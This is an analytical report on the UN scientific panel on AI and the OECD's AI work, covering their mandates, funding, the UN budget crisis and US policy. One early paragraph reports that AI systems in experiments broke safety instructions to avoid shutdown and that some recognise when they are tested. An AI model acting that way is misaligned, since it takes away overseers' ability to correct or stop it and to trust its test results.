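The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Geneva meeting. Members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. According to the United Nations transcript, Ressa said at the launch that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. The first full annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

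The panel's central warning is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or control them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 percent to 45 percent in 16 months. The length of some software tasks that AI agents can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. Testing became harder over the same period because models may have memorized the answers to public tests, and some can recognize when they are being tested. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions.

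The panel calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, they may have lost the chance. For example, one study found that employment fell roughly 15 percent in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel concluded that research does not yet support a clear view of how AI will change the labour market.

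Much of the text is about who has power over the technology. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 percent and the rest of the world has 10 percent. Private companies developed 91 percent of notable models in 2025. Generative AI systems perform well in only a handful of more than 7,000 languages, including English, and their errors in the others can be dangerous. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak.

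The panel also gives examples of benefits, including AI's help in screening more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that causes blindness. The screening worked because a care network already existed to treat those who needed it.

The UN panel covers bias, privacy and environmental harm, all of which the Report dropped from its 2026 edition. The panel has also named AI and the environment as a subject for a later brief. The Report dropped copyright too, and none of the panel's seven domains is devoted to it. But the panel's document is about 50 pages long before the references, and each subject gets only a few paragraphs. The panel lists environmental effects among the areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions.

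### Signs of political caution

Some of the panel's caution was intentional. Ressa said its 40 members built "toward the center" to reach agreement, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She described the result as "the minimum we all agree on". At the same press conference, Bengio said that recommendations would politicize the work, and mentioned the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as something to avoid.

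The panel's avoidance of names is clearest where it discusses a government's conduct. A box on elections describes cloned voices of "a sitting Head of State" in calls urging people not to vote in a primary, without naming Joe Biden or the New Hampshire primary of January 2024. The box also describes a presidential election that a court annulled over digital interference, but identifies the country as Romania only in a footnote. Elsewhere the panel cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated states with tighter media control more favourably, but does not name any of those states.

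The panel also places the chipmaker TSMC in "East Asia". TSMC is based in Taiwan, which is not a UN member and which China claims. The same sentence places the Dutch company ASML in "Europe", so the panel may only be naming regions out of habit, but "East Asia" is also the wording least likely to offend Beijing.

The panel was blunt on other matters, naming the United States and China as the places where AI power is concentrated and warning that such concentration could enable "authoritarian capture". It also wrote that poor risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes. The panel published these passages even though they could annoy both governments. It seems restrained about accusing particular states, which is ordinary UN practice, but much less so about describing risks.

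The panel also went beyond description in places. It wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for safer systems, and that governance most urgently needs to shift from moderating content to regulating the design of systems. Some of its suggestions favour the UN, its host. It called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuing talks between governments, developers and scientists, and suggested that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres may help poorer countries. Readers in Washington who already suspect the UN of wanting more authority over AI will find some support in those suggestions.

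In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the technology writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI is political despite its apparent neutrality, because lawmakers may copy a definition in which nobody is responsible for what a system does. The panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions no objectives or designers. In 2019 the OECD had defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design. Salvaggio attributes the panel's wording partly to Bengio's concern with AI that behaves in ways its makers didn't foresee.

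Salvaggio is right about the wording, and a definition from the UN could well spread, but the wording is weak evidence that the panel was cautious towards companies. The panel wrote that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and that private firms make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage that blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. Members afraid of offending developers would be unlikely to have kept those sentences. The OECD had also dropped "human-defined" three years earlier, so the panel was following a trend in official definitions.

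Tucker and colleagues make the stronger criticism that the panel published a "smoothed" consensus, with no minority views and no explanation of how it ranked its subjects, even though it describes its job as documenting both consensus and disagreement. They suspect that the emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk reflects the research interests of prominent members. They also found no published declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and even the IPCC, which keeps them confidential, has a standing committee to review them.

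Tucker and colleagues add that none of this is evidence of capture, and that the six-week writing period may explain much of it. The panel reports uncertainty within the research, as with the American and Danish employment studies, but it doesn't report where its 40 members disagreed, beyond a disclaimer that no member is expected to endorse every point. So when a claim is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the evidence was thin, time was short or somebody objected.

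### The 2027 review and the end of the members' terms

The panel's members wrote that its scientific character should make its findings "resilient to political cycles". The panel itself still depends on decisions by governments, the first of which may come in 2027. Under the resolution's last paragraph, the Assembly "may" decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at its 82nd session, during a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. UN members first committed to creating the panel in that 2024 agreement.

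The UN General Assembly draft before the 24 June version would have required members to review the panel, but did not mention ending it. The adopted clause does not require members to do anything, but it explicitly raises the question of whether the panel should continue.

If the Assembly decides nothing, the panel will most likely continue. The paragraph that establishes it sets no expiry date, and the word "may" does not require the Assembly to renew it. The UN's FAQ calls the panel a "standing" mechanism, in contrast to the earlier, temporary advisory body. Because the Assembly could have set a closing date and didn't, a government that wanted to end the panel would probably have to win a vote, although it could argue that terms which need "continuation" lapse without it. It would lose that vote badly if countries voted as they did in February 2026.

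The Dialogue is in a similar position. Participants at a July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarized thought it had a mandate to convene only once more. The resolution names venues for 2026 and 2027, but it describes these as initial venues and provides for a meeting every year. If the Dialogue stopped, the panel would lose the forum where it must present its report.

Sources conflict on when the review will happen. Tanner and colleagues say it will coincide with the second Dialogue, in May 2027. The UN's FAQ also says the two will coincide, but places the review in the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens on 7 September 2027, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *82nd session of the UN General Assembly*. The FAQ's two claims can't both be right, because May falls in the 81st session. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*, which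 tracks the Compact, schedules talks from September 2026 to September 2027 on how to run the review, so governments will still be arranging it in May. Under the resolution, the results of the second Dialogue also feed into the review, so the review must come later. It will most likely take place in the last third of 2027. By then governments will have seen the preliminary report and, if the panel keeps to its timetable, one full annual report.

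A new Secretary-General takes office in January 2027. Guterres promoted the panel, proposed its members and presented its first report. His successor can't dismiss the members, but will oversee ODET, can increase or cut the secretariat's staff, and will propose the next 40 members. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, so Washington has more influence over the choice of Secretary-General than over the choice of panel members.

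The terms of all 40 members end on 11 February 2029, which is probably the most important date for the panel. If the Assembly has made no appointments by then, the panel will still exist but have no members. The resolution contains no procedure for reappointing members or keeping them on until successors arrive. The first round of appointments took four and a half months from the open call to the vote. A second round on the same timetable would have to begin in September 2028, while the American administration that voted against the first is still in office.

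## Who pays for the UN panel

The panel members' terms run to February 2029, but nobody has publicly promised funding for that long. When the UN General Assembly created the panel, it covered funding in two short paragraphs and gave no figure.

### Borrowed staff and voluntary gifts

The resolution asks the Secretary-General to arrange secretariat support for the panel "within existing resources and mandates". It gives the panel no budget line of its own, so the UN has to support it with staff it already employs for other purposes. If the offices that lend those staff shrink, the panel has no separate money to replace them.

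In the other paragraph, the Assembly encourages governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The money can be used, for example, to support travel for people from developing countries. The Assembly set no minimum, asked for no pledges beyond a single year and excluded no type of donor. An AI company could therefore help pay for the panel that assesses its products, as long as the gift was disclosed. No AI company was on the donor list in July 2026.

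The Assembly could still give the panel a budget line later. It is unclear whether the UN's 2027 budget includes any money for it.

The resolution doesn't mention paying the members. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio told governments in June that most members had two or three panel meetings a week. Ressa said they had all spent much more time on the panel than they expected. Their employers, which include universities and large American technology companies, are presumably donating some of that time, but the list of donors doesn't include this contribution.

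### Four donors and 21 staff

On the last page of its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic organization of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The secretariat thanks them for "financial and in-kind contributions" and says the panel could not have done its work without them. This is probably true, because the resolution provided no money for bringing 40 people together from around the world.

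Tucker and colleagues object that the list gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't separate cash from in-kind help. A reader can't tell whether Spain lent a meeting room or paid most of the year's costs. The list arguably complies with the resolution, which requires only that contributions be public, but it falls short of the "full transparency" that the resolution gives as the reason for this requirement.

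Spain's contribution is the easiest to guess. Much of it may have gone to hosting the panel's only in-person meeting before the report, in Madrid in April 2026, although the published list doesn't show who paid for the meeting. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, told the Assembly that the meeting had been crucial for settling the report's structure and scope, and he asked governments to keep funding such meetings. The panel probably doesn't have a secure travel budget, since he had to make this appeal four months after its appointment.

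Travel is also likely to be one of the larger costs. The United Nations (2026) said in a press release that more than 30 of the panel's 40 members would attend the Geneva Dialogue in July. Roughly half of the 40 are nationals of developing countries, so without travel support, the members who missed meetings might well be the ones governments had worked hardest to include.

The publicity rule has another gap, because it covers gifts to the panel but not a donor's other interests. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged in September that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but without published amounts, conditions or declarations of interest, the panel has little evidence to offer in its defence.

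The panel's secretariat has 21 named staff, two of whom handle fundraising and logistics. Twelve work in the UN Secretariat itself: nine in the digital office (ODET), two in the human rights office and one in the Department of Peace Operations. The other nine come from bodies with their own budgets, namely UNESCO (three), the United Nations University (three), the International Telecommunication Union (two) and the UN's industrial development agency (one). The panel doesn't disclose how much of their time the 21 staff spend on its work, but the coordinator, Gill, can't be full-time because he also runs ODET.

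This mixture spreads the risk a little. A crisis in the UN's main budget directly affects the offices that employ just over half the staff, while the rest depend on other budgets. Those budgets have problems too, since the United States has also withdrawn from UNESCO.

Other UN departments help with conferences, communications and maps. At publication, the page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offered the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. Either the short timetable or a lack of money could explain the missing translations.

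### How the UN collects its money

The UN's regular budget pays for its core staff, its meetings and much of its political and human rights work, while peacekeeping has separate budgets. Member states finance the regular budget through assessed contributions, and every three years the General Assembly adopts a scale that sets each state's percentage. The formula starts with a country's share of world income and reduces it for countries with heavy foreign debt or low income per person. No state pays more than 22 percent of the budget or less than 0.001 percent.

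For 2025 to 2027, the United States pays the maximum of 22 percent and China pays just over 20 percent. Japan pays about 7 percent, Germany just under 6, and Britain and France about 4 each. Together, these six countries owe more than 60 percent of the total. Japan and Germany are also two of the panel's four donors.

Member states must pay within 30 days of the Secretary-General's bill, which normally goes out around the start of the year, but many pay months late. According to the Reuters report *Exclusive-US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt* (Pamuk and Farge, 2026), 129 of the 193 members had paid in full by 18 August 2026. China had not yet done so. Late payment causes problems for the UN even when the money eventually comes, because it has to pay salaries every month.

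Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state loses its General Assembly vote once its arrears reach two full years' dues. The Assembly can make an exception if the state could not pay for reasons beyond its control. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, told Reuters in August that the United States would probably lose its vote in January 2027 unless it made further payments.

Losing its General Assembly vote would embarrass Washington but make little difference to the panel. The United States has one vote in 193, and it lost the vote on the panel's members by 115 votes. If the loss lasted into late 2027, the United States could not vote on whether to continue the panel, but its diplomats could still speak and lobby. It would also keep its veto in the Security Council, including over the choice of Secretary-General. Article 19 gives the United States a reason to pay just enough to keep its arrears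 under the limit, but it doesn't give the UN a dependable income.

### The cash crisis of 2025 and 2026

The United States paid the UN nothing in 2025, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026), an Associated Press story. Early in 2026 Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" unless all members paid or the Assembly overhauled the UN's financial rules. One of those rules requires the UN to credit its members for unspent money, even if it was unspent because the UN never received it. The Trump administration paid $160 million in February, shortly after the warning.

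By then the UN had made large cuts. Guterres had proposed abolishing about 2,700 posts, nearly a fifth of those the regular budget paid for. The Assembly approved a budget of about $3.45 billion for 2026, and Pamuk and Farge put the reduction at 9.2 percent. The UN has also moved more than 2,000 jobs from New York, Geneva and other expensive cities to cheaper ones.

A smaller budget doesn't help much if members don't pay their dues. In July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the organization had been counting on receiving about 90 percent of the year's dues. In May the UN put American arrears at more than $4 billion: $2.04 billion for the regular budget, $2.2 billion for peacekeeping and $44 million for international tribunals. The Associated Press later gave a total of about $5 billion, with a higher figure for peacekeeping, but the US government says it owes much less.

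In August, Reuters reported that the United States planned to pay $725 million to the UN's regular budget before Trump's speech to the General Assembly in September. Reuters had seen a State Department letter notifying Congress, dated 4 August. The Associated Press also obtained the notifications, which included another $125 million for peacekeeping in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The documents show that the administration planned to pay, but they don't confirm that the money arrived. Some Republicans in Congress objected. One congressional aide said the notifications did not appear strong enough on withholding money from the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.

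The sum is close to one year's American share of the regular budget (22 percent of $3.45 billion, or about $760 million), but it would clear just over a third of what the United States owed to that budget in May. Ronny Patz, a specialist in UN finance at the German think tank IDOS, told Reuters that a big payment would get the UN through the year, though still with no reserves. Without it, he said, the UN might struggle to pay salaries and stay open in the last two or three months of 2026. The panel will then be in the middle of work on its first full annual report, due in May 2027.

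### What a shortfall could mean for the annual report

The UN hasn't published what the panel costs or how a cash shortage would affect the people who support it, so the rough calculation below illustrates the scale and is not a forecast.

Suppose that the panel's 12 staff in the UN Secretariat all work for it full time, that the regular budget pays all of them, and that any shortfall reduces their work by the same percentage. They would have about ten months between the preliminary report in July 2026 and the Dialogue in May 2027, or about 120 person-months of work.

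| Case | Share of dues missing | Staff lost, out of 12 | Months of work lost, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members pay 90 percent of dues, as the controller expected for 2026 | 10% | 1.2 | 12 |
| The United States pays nothing, as in 2025, and everyone else pays in full | 22% | 2.6 | 26 |

In the milder case the panel loses about one staff member. It could probably still publish on time, perhaps with fewer translations or one fewer brief. In the harsher case it loses more staff than now handle fundraising and logistics. The members could still write, since most of their meetings are online and the United Nations University's budget covers the three people who help them with drafting. But the members would have to do more of the work of organizing travel, chasing comments and looking for donors themselves, or leave it undone.

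The assumptions overstate the panel's losses in some ways and understate them in others. Most of the 12 probably have other duties, so the panel has fewer months of work to lose. The human rights office gets much of its income from gifts, and the Department of Peace Operations has peacekeeping money. But an office short of cash usually leaves vacancies open rather than cutting everyone's hours by a tenth. If one of the two fundraising and logistics posts is vacant, the panel loses half of that team. An ODET short of staff might also protect its own policy work first, because the resolution gave it no extra money for the panel.

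A shortfall of this size would probably not stop the report, but would make it less detailed or delay it. Several years of shortfalls in a row would be more dangerous, because the panel has no financial reserve and its members could return to their other jobs.

### Whether gifts protect the panel

Voluntary funding is attractive when the largest payer of assessed contributions, the United States, is hostile. The United States does not donate to the panel, so it has no donation to withdraw. Its unpaid dues hurt the offices that lend staff to the panel, but they don't directly reduce what Germany, Japan or Spain chooses to give.

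Having no budget line may also help. The Assembly usually agrees the UN budget by consensus, which gives a large payer much more influence than an ordinary vote would. If the panel had a line, American negotiators could try to strike it out every year. Even if they failed, Washington could subtract its share of the cost from what it pays. It already does this with activities it dislikes. Pamuk and Farge report that it has held back about $153.4 million in "policy-based withholdings", including $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council. Work that ODET and other offices absorb into their ordinary duties is harder to single out.

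The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), an academic body that reviews research for policymakers, relies on donors by choice. On its *Partnership and funding* page, IPSP argues that selecting funders carefully and having many of them "ensures" that the panel works without interference. "Ensures" is too strong, and IPSP is asking for money, but the reasoning is sound if the donors really are numerous. The funding plan on the same page rises from €1.5 million to €2.5 million over 2024 to 2027. If the UN panel needed a similar amount, it would cost less than 0.1% of the UN regular budget. A few middle-sized governments could cover that between them, and the panel could replace a lost donor fairly easily.

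The UN panel has only four donors, and none has announced a multi-year pledge. Germany, Japan and Spain are friendly now, but their governments change, and a finance minister looking for savings can drop a small grant without attracting much notice. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has had trouble securing funding despite its long record. An IPCC fundraising paper says its secretariat wrote to member countries in July 2025 asking for larger contributions. The secretariat also reduced staff travel where it could and left a junior post vacant.

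Donors may also affect what the panel studies. At the June briefing, the European Union suggested subjects for the panel's thematic briefs, including the environment, children, cybersecurity and the labour market. Ressa said the members had already discussed briefs on the environment and child safety. Governments are entitled to make suggestions, and these subjects are obvious enough that the overlap isn't evidence of influence. But Germany and Spain belong to the EU, and if either offered to pay for one brief and not another, the panel might find it hard to refuse. Ressa listed safeguards against interference, including strict limits on who can see documents or attend meetings. These can keep donors out of meetings, but they don't provide money for work that nobody will fund.

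Another difficulty is that the staff who raise the panel's money work for ODET, which also has to fund its own programmes amid the competition for donations that Oweke described for the Council on Foreign Relations. ODET therefore has an interest in what donors think of the panel, even if it never changes the scientific text.

Tucker and colleagues point out that a body which warns about concentrated AI power is funded by three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. They recommend pooled or ring-fenced contributions instead of earmarked national gifts, so that no government's money is tied to a particular output. Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, disclosed that it has itself received grants from the Omidyar Network. The coincidence suggests that few foundations pay for independent work on AI governance. It may be hard to find a fifth or sixth donor with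 no stake in the subject.

Two recent papers on other kinds of AI oversight reach similar conclusions about the form the money should take. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), on the testing of AI systems used in Africa, finds that project grants can pay for good individual evaluations but do not by themselves build lasting teams that gain expertise and follow a model through its updates. Although an assessment panel doesn't need its own computers, it does need people who remember how the last report was made. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a new body to judge who controls AI laboratories, funded by a levy on laboratories and investors that goes into a pooled account others administer at arm's length. Donors would have to commit two years of funding before the body published its first judgement. The UN panel, by contrast, published within five months of its appointment, while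 it was still appealing for money to meet again.

On balance, gifts protect the panel from Washington better than a share of the regular budget would, because the United States paid none of its dues in 2025. They protect it less well from friendly governments losing interest, and the panel is needlessly easy to attack because the amounts aren't published. Donors could fix much of this without another vote in the Assembly, because the resolution already allows them to give and doesn't stop them from pooling their money or pledging it several years ahead. Funding the panel two years in advance would cost about €5 million at the rate the social progress panel planned for.

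## The OECD's AI work and its member governments

The UN panel has to find donors before it can hold a meeting, while the OECD's members pay compulsory fees that support a permanent staff in Paris. The OECD's founding treaty also has no expiry date. However, its consensus rule lets a single member hold up most decisions, and the United States pays more than any other member. The United States had no such veto over the other two bodies. It voted against the UN panel's members and lost, and the Report never needed US approval.

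### What the OECD produces on AI

The OECD's best-known work on AI is its AI Principles, which members adopted in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The first Trump administration supported them, and the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them a month later. Five of the ten principles are for people who build and use AI, and cover areas including human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. The other five are for governments, and cover areas including research funding and worker training. The principles are a recommendation, so they aren't legally binding on governments.

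Ministers revised the Principles in May 2024. Under the revised text, there should be ways to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. Ministers also added a reference to misinformation and gave the environment more prominence. The Principles are a form of policy coordination, in which governments agreed on what ought to happen without first having to establish a scientific finding.

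The AI Policy Observatory, a website that opened in 2020, mainly collects national AI policies and data from dozens of countries rather than assessing them. Since 2023 the OECD has also run an incidents monitor, which uses software to search news reports for events in which AI caused harm or plausibly could have. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026), Cormann told the Delhi summit in February that the monthly average had risen from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025. Some of that rise is probably due to extra coverage, since journalists write far more about AI than they did in 2022. The monitor's main strength is that it doesn't need permission from companies, but it will miss any failure the press doesn't report.

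The closest thing to the Report is the work of the OECD's expert group on AI futures, whose co-chairs have included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi. In November 2024 the OECD published the group's assessment of ten possible benefits of AI, ten risks and ten policy priorities. The risks included cyberattacks, competitive races between developers, extreme concentration of power, and poor methods for aligning AI with human values. Unlike the Report, the group also recommended policies, including clearer liability rules and "red lines" that AI developers should not cross.

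The OECD's AI capability indicators, published in June 2025, are also scientific assessment. They rate AI on nine five-level scales of human ability, such as language, problem solving and social interaction. Experts put the leading systems of late 2024 mostly at levels two and three. Those ratings are now badly out of date, but the OECD can rate newer systems on the same scales.

The OECD's most direct involvement with AI companies comes from the G7. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code, a questionnaire on which companies describe how they identify risks, test and secure their models, and organize oversight. The first 20 sets of answers came out that April, from organizations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft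 and OpenAI. Companies take part voluntarily, and the OECD publishes their answers without verifying them. The framework serves mainly to coordinate policy, and the evidence it produces for assessors consists of the companies' own accounts.

The OECD added two more coordination tools the day before Cormann's speech. An AI Index helps governments measure their progress in carrying out the Principles, and guidance on "due diligence" sets out the steps companies should take to find and prevent harm from their use of AI.

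Scientific assessment is therefore a small part of the OECD's AI work. It has no regular cycle of editions like the Report's, and most of the other AI work would continue if the futures group stopped meeting. The OECD also contributes to the Report by nominating an adviser.

### One member, one veto

The OECD's founding Convention, signed in December 1960, gives each member one vote. Under Article 6, decisions and recommendations require the "mutual agreement" of all members. If a member abstains, the others can still go ahead, but the result does not apply to that member. A government that dislikes a new AI recommendation can therefore abstain and be exempt from it, or vote no and block it for everyone.

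Members can make exceptions to the unanimity rule if they all agree. Since 2006 they have let a qualified majority settle a limited set of questions, though the more important decisions still need every member's agreement. A qualified majority decision passes with the support of 60 percent of members unless at least three members that together pay a quarter of the core budget oppose it, so the United States could not block one alone.

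Under Article 17 of the OECD Convention, a member can leave simply by giving twelve months' notice to the French government, the treaty's depositary. The notice period gives the other members one budget year to adjust.

The Convention also gives the staff some protection. The Secretary-General serves for five years, and neither the Secretary-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government. But the Council, where all the members sit, appoints the Secretary-General, so anyone who wants the job or a second term needs to be acceptable to the US government.

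### How a project gets approved

The OECD plans its work in two-year programmes. Ministers and the Secretary-General set broad priorities, and committees of national officials then propose and rank projects. The main committee for AI is the digital policy committee, which has a working party on AI governance. The secretariat works out the costs, a budget committee examines them, and the Council adopts the programme and the budget together.

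A government could fight an AI project in the Council, but its officials would attract less attention by opposing it in committee, where they can rank it low, narrow its scope or ask for another round of comments. Committee mandates also expire after a fixed number of years, which occasionally gives members a chance to argue about whether a subject belongs in the OECD.

Members get another chance to change a report when it is finished. Committees often approve reports through a written procedure, in which a draft passes if no delegation objects by a deadline, so one delegation can hold up the text until the staff change a sentence. The OECD can also publish papers under the Secretary-General's responsibility, with a notice that they don't necessarily reflect the members' official views. These papers are better insulated, but governments can disown them more easily, as they can the Report.

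Much of the data work isn't subject to these controls, because delegates don't vote on each entry in the incidents monitor. They could cut the monitor's funding or staff in the next programme, but they can't easily remove an embarrassing incident.

The consensus rule also protects existing OECD text, so a hostile government can block new text far more easily than it can delete old text. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told an American standards agency to remove references to misinformation and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The OECD Principles also cover misinformation and the environment, but the administration would need the agreement of the other 37 members to remove those passages.

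The timing of the next programme therefore matters. Members settled the current one, for 2025 and 2026, largely while Biden was president. The programme for 2027 and 2028 is the first that the second Trump administration has been able to influence from the start.

### Who pays

Every member contributes to the OECD's core budget, which came to a little over €200 million a year in the early 2020s. The members divide part of it equally and the rest according to the size of their economies. The American share has been about a fifth. The OECD also has optional programmes, such as the International Energy Agency and the PISA tests of school pupils, which have separate budgets that only the participating countries pay for.

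Governments and others can add voluntary contributions for particular projects, and a good deal of this money has gone to AI work. Germany's labour ministry has paid for a programme on AI, work and skills, and the European Commission has supported the database of national AI policies. It is unclear how much of the AI work overall these contributions fund.

This mixture of funding protects different projects from different governments. If the United States stopped paying its fees, the OECD would lose about a fifth of its core income, but the Secretary-General could spread the cuts across many subjects besides AI. Research on AI and jobs could lose its main sponsor if Germany lost interest, though the core budget would barely change. A donor can also rescue a project that the committees ranked low, provided that it fits the agreed programme. The OECD's AI work probably leans towards employment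 and economic policy partly because ministries have offered to fund those subjects.

### The merger with the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in June 2020 as a Canadian and French initiative, with 15 founding members and a secretariat at the OECD. It was meant to bring governments and outside experts together on practical AI projects. The first Trump administration was initially reluctant to join, but did so before the launch.

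In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, GPAI and the OECD merged their AI work under the GPAI name. All OECD countries became members, on an equal footing with non-OECD members such as India, Brazil and Singapore. China is not a member. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46 countries, according to Digital Watch.

Before the merger, Canada and Quebec paid for a centre in Montreal to support GPAI's experts, and France supported one in Paris. Japan opened a third in Tokyo in 2024. These centres gave GPAI some resources outside the OECD's budget, but each depended on its host government. It is less clear how the members now divide the cost of the central staff in Paris.

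The merger both helps and hurts political insulation. GPAI gained a more durable home, and the OECD gained a way to include large developing countries without admitting them as full members. But experts who had worked in a small separate body now work alongside a committee system in which governments are used to giving approval. With more members, the staff also have to consider objections from more governments. Saudi Arabia, for instance, is unlikely to welcome a frank study of AI and surveillance.

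### The tax deal and the review of international organizations

American hostility to the OECD since January 2025 has mostly been about tax. In 2021, nearly 140 countries in talks organized by the OECD agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinationals. On the first day of his second term, Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States and told the Treasury to prepare possible retaliation.

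Two weeks later Trump ordered a wider review. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), Executive Order 14199 gave Secretary of State Marco Rubio 180 days to examine every international organization the United States belongs to. Rubio had to decide whether each was contrary to American interests, whether it could be reformed, and whether the country should leave.

Conservatives had already been pressing for a break with the OECD. In *Trump should defund the OECD*, Conda, who once ran Rubio's Senate office, called it a "leftist bureaucracy" that wants bigger government and higher taxes. Financial News' *US Leaving International Organizations One After Another* (2025) reported that summer that Republicans had introduced a bill to stop American funding for the OECD because they were angry about the minimum tax and taxes on digital companies, not about artificial intelligence.

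The other governments conceded the main point. In June 2025 the G7 agreed in outline to exempt American multinationals from the most important parts of the minimum tax, and Republicans in Congress dropped a retaliatory tax on foreign investors. According to Santos, an editor at the tax research body IBFD, the OECD announced on 5 January 2026 that more than 145 jurisdictions had agreed on a package to implement the minimum tax. The package included the American exemption.

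Two days later Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies. Neither the OECD nor GPAI was on the list. The list went beyond UN organizations to include 35 other bodies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The tax package may have helped keep the OECD off the list, although a list that long was presumably almost finished by 5 January, and the G7 had agreed on the package's principle six months earlier.

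Karsu (2026) noted in *United States Announces Withdrawal from 66 International Organizations* that the administration was still reviewing other bodies, so the OECD's omission from the list wasn't final. If the administration decided to leave the OECD, the United States would remain a member into the following year because of the twelve months' notice.

### A member that may not be paying

American budget documents suggest that the United States stayed in the OECD without giving it much money. In September 2025 the State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) listed what the United States had paid international organizations that fiscal year and what it still planned to pay. The plan covered the remaining dues of some very small bodies in full, including $33,000 for the International Copper Study Group and $16,000 for the International Seed Testing Association.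 The letter did not list the OECD among the organizations already paid or those still owed money.

The State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) for fiscal year 2027 confirms the gap. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and each American fiscal year begins the previous October.

| Organization | 2025 (estimate) | 2026 (paid by 1 March) | 2027 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
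| UN regular budget | 327.0 | 125.0 | 0 |
| World Trade Organization | 28.5 | Not yet decided | 0 |
| International Telecommunication Union | 14.5 | Not yet decided | 14.5 |
| World Health Organization | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OECD | 0 | Not yet decided | 0 |

The zero for 2025 may not mean that the United States failed to pay the OECD, because these documents cover only one American account and not the OECD's own record of payments. The United States might have paid its 2025 dues early with money from the year before. The OECD's absence from the list of debts also proves little, because the International Labour Organization is absent too, and it charges the United States a fee.

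Officials probably held the OECD's money back while they reviewed American membership, since the State Department was not short of funds. It planned to carry $95.7 million over into the next year, which would probably have covered the OECD's entire bill. Another $520.6 million that Congress had approved for dues expired unspent after Trump proposed to cancel it.

The 2026 entry is more encouraging for the OECD. The State Department marked it as undecided and said that organizations marked this way might still receive money, while several bodies the United States is leaving, such as the International Renewable Energy Agency, have a dash. About $1.24 billion of that year's funds was still unallocated.

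For 2027 the administration requested money for only seven organizations, including NATO, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The request left out the OECD, but it also left out dozens of other bodies, including the World Trade Organization and the World Customs Organization, so the OECD was not singled out. It included the ITU even though the ITU lends two staff to the UN panel, which Washington voted against. The administration also asked for permission to pay extra dues from a separate $5 billion fund if it chose to.

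Congress has not accepted the request so far. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026) puts the proposed cut to international dues at 79 percent. In July the House of Representatives passed a bill with $799.7 million for dues and peacekeeping combined, well above the administration's request but 69.5 percent below the 2026 level. A temporary law keeps most spending near last year's level until 11 December 2026. Judging by 2025, the administration may not spend the money even if Congress provides it.

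A member that keeps its seat while withholding its fees is awkward for the OECD, because that member still has a veto in the Council and its officials still take part in committees. The other members can cut the budget or make up the difference, but they can't outvote the United States on most questions. An American official may find withholding fees more attractive than leaving.

### American conduct on AI

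OECD committees meet in private, so outsiders learn little about what American delegates say there about AI. The administration's published policy is a better guide. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 named the OECD, the UN, the G7 and others in a complaint about burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct and Chinese influence in international AI governance. The OECD's reporting framework is for a code of conduct, though the code is voluntary and American companies helped supply its content.

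The plan called for American diplomats to use their position in these organizations to argue for approaches that favour innovation and counter authoritarian governments. It did not recommend leaving them. Making that case is relatively easy in the OECD, because neither China nor Russia is a member. When the United States opposed the UN panel in February 2026, it said it would work with like-minded countries instead, and the OECD is one of the few places where most of those countries already discuss AI.

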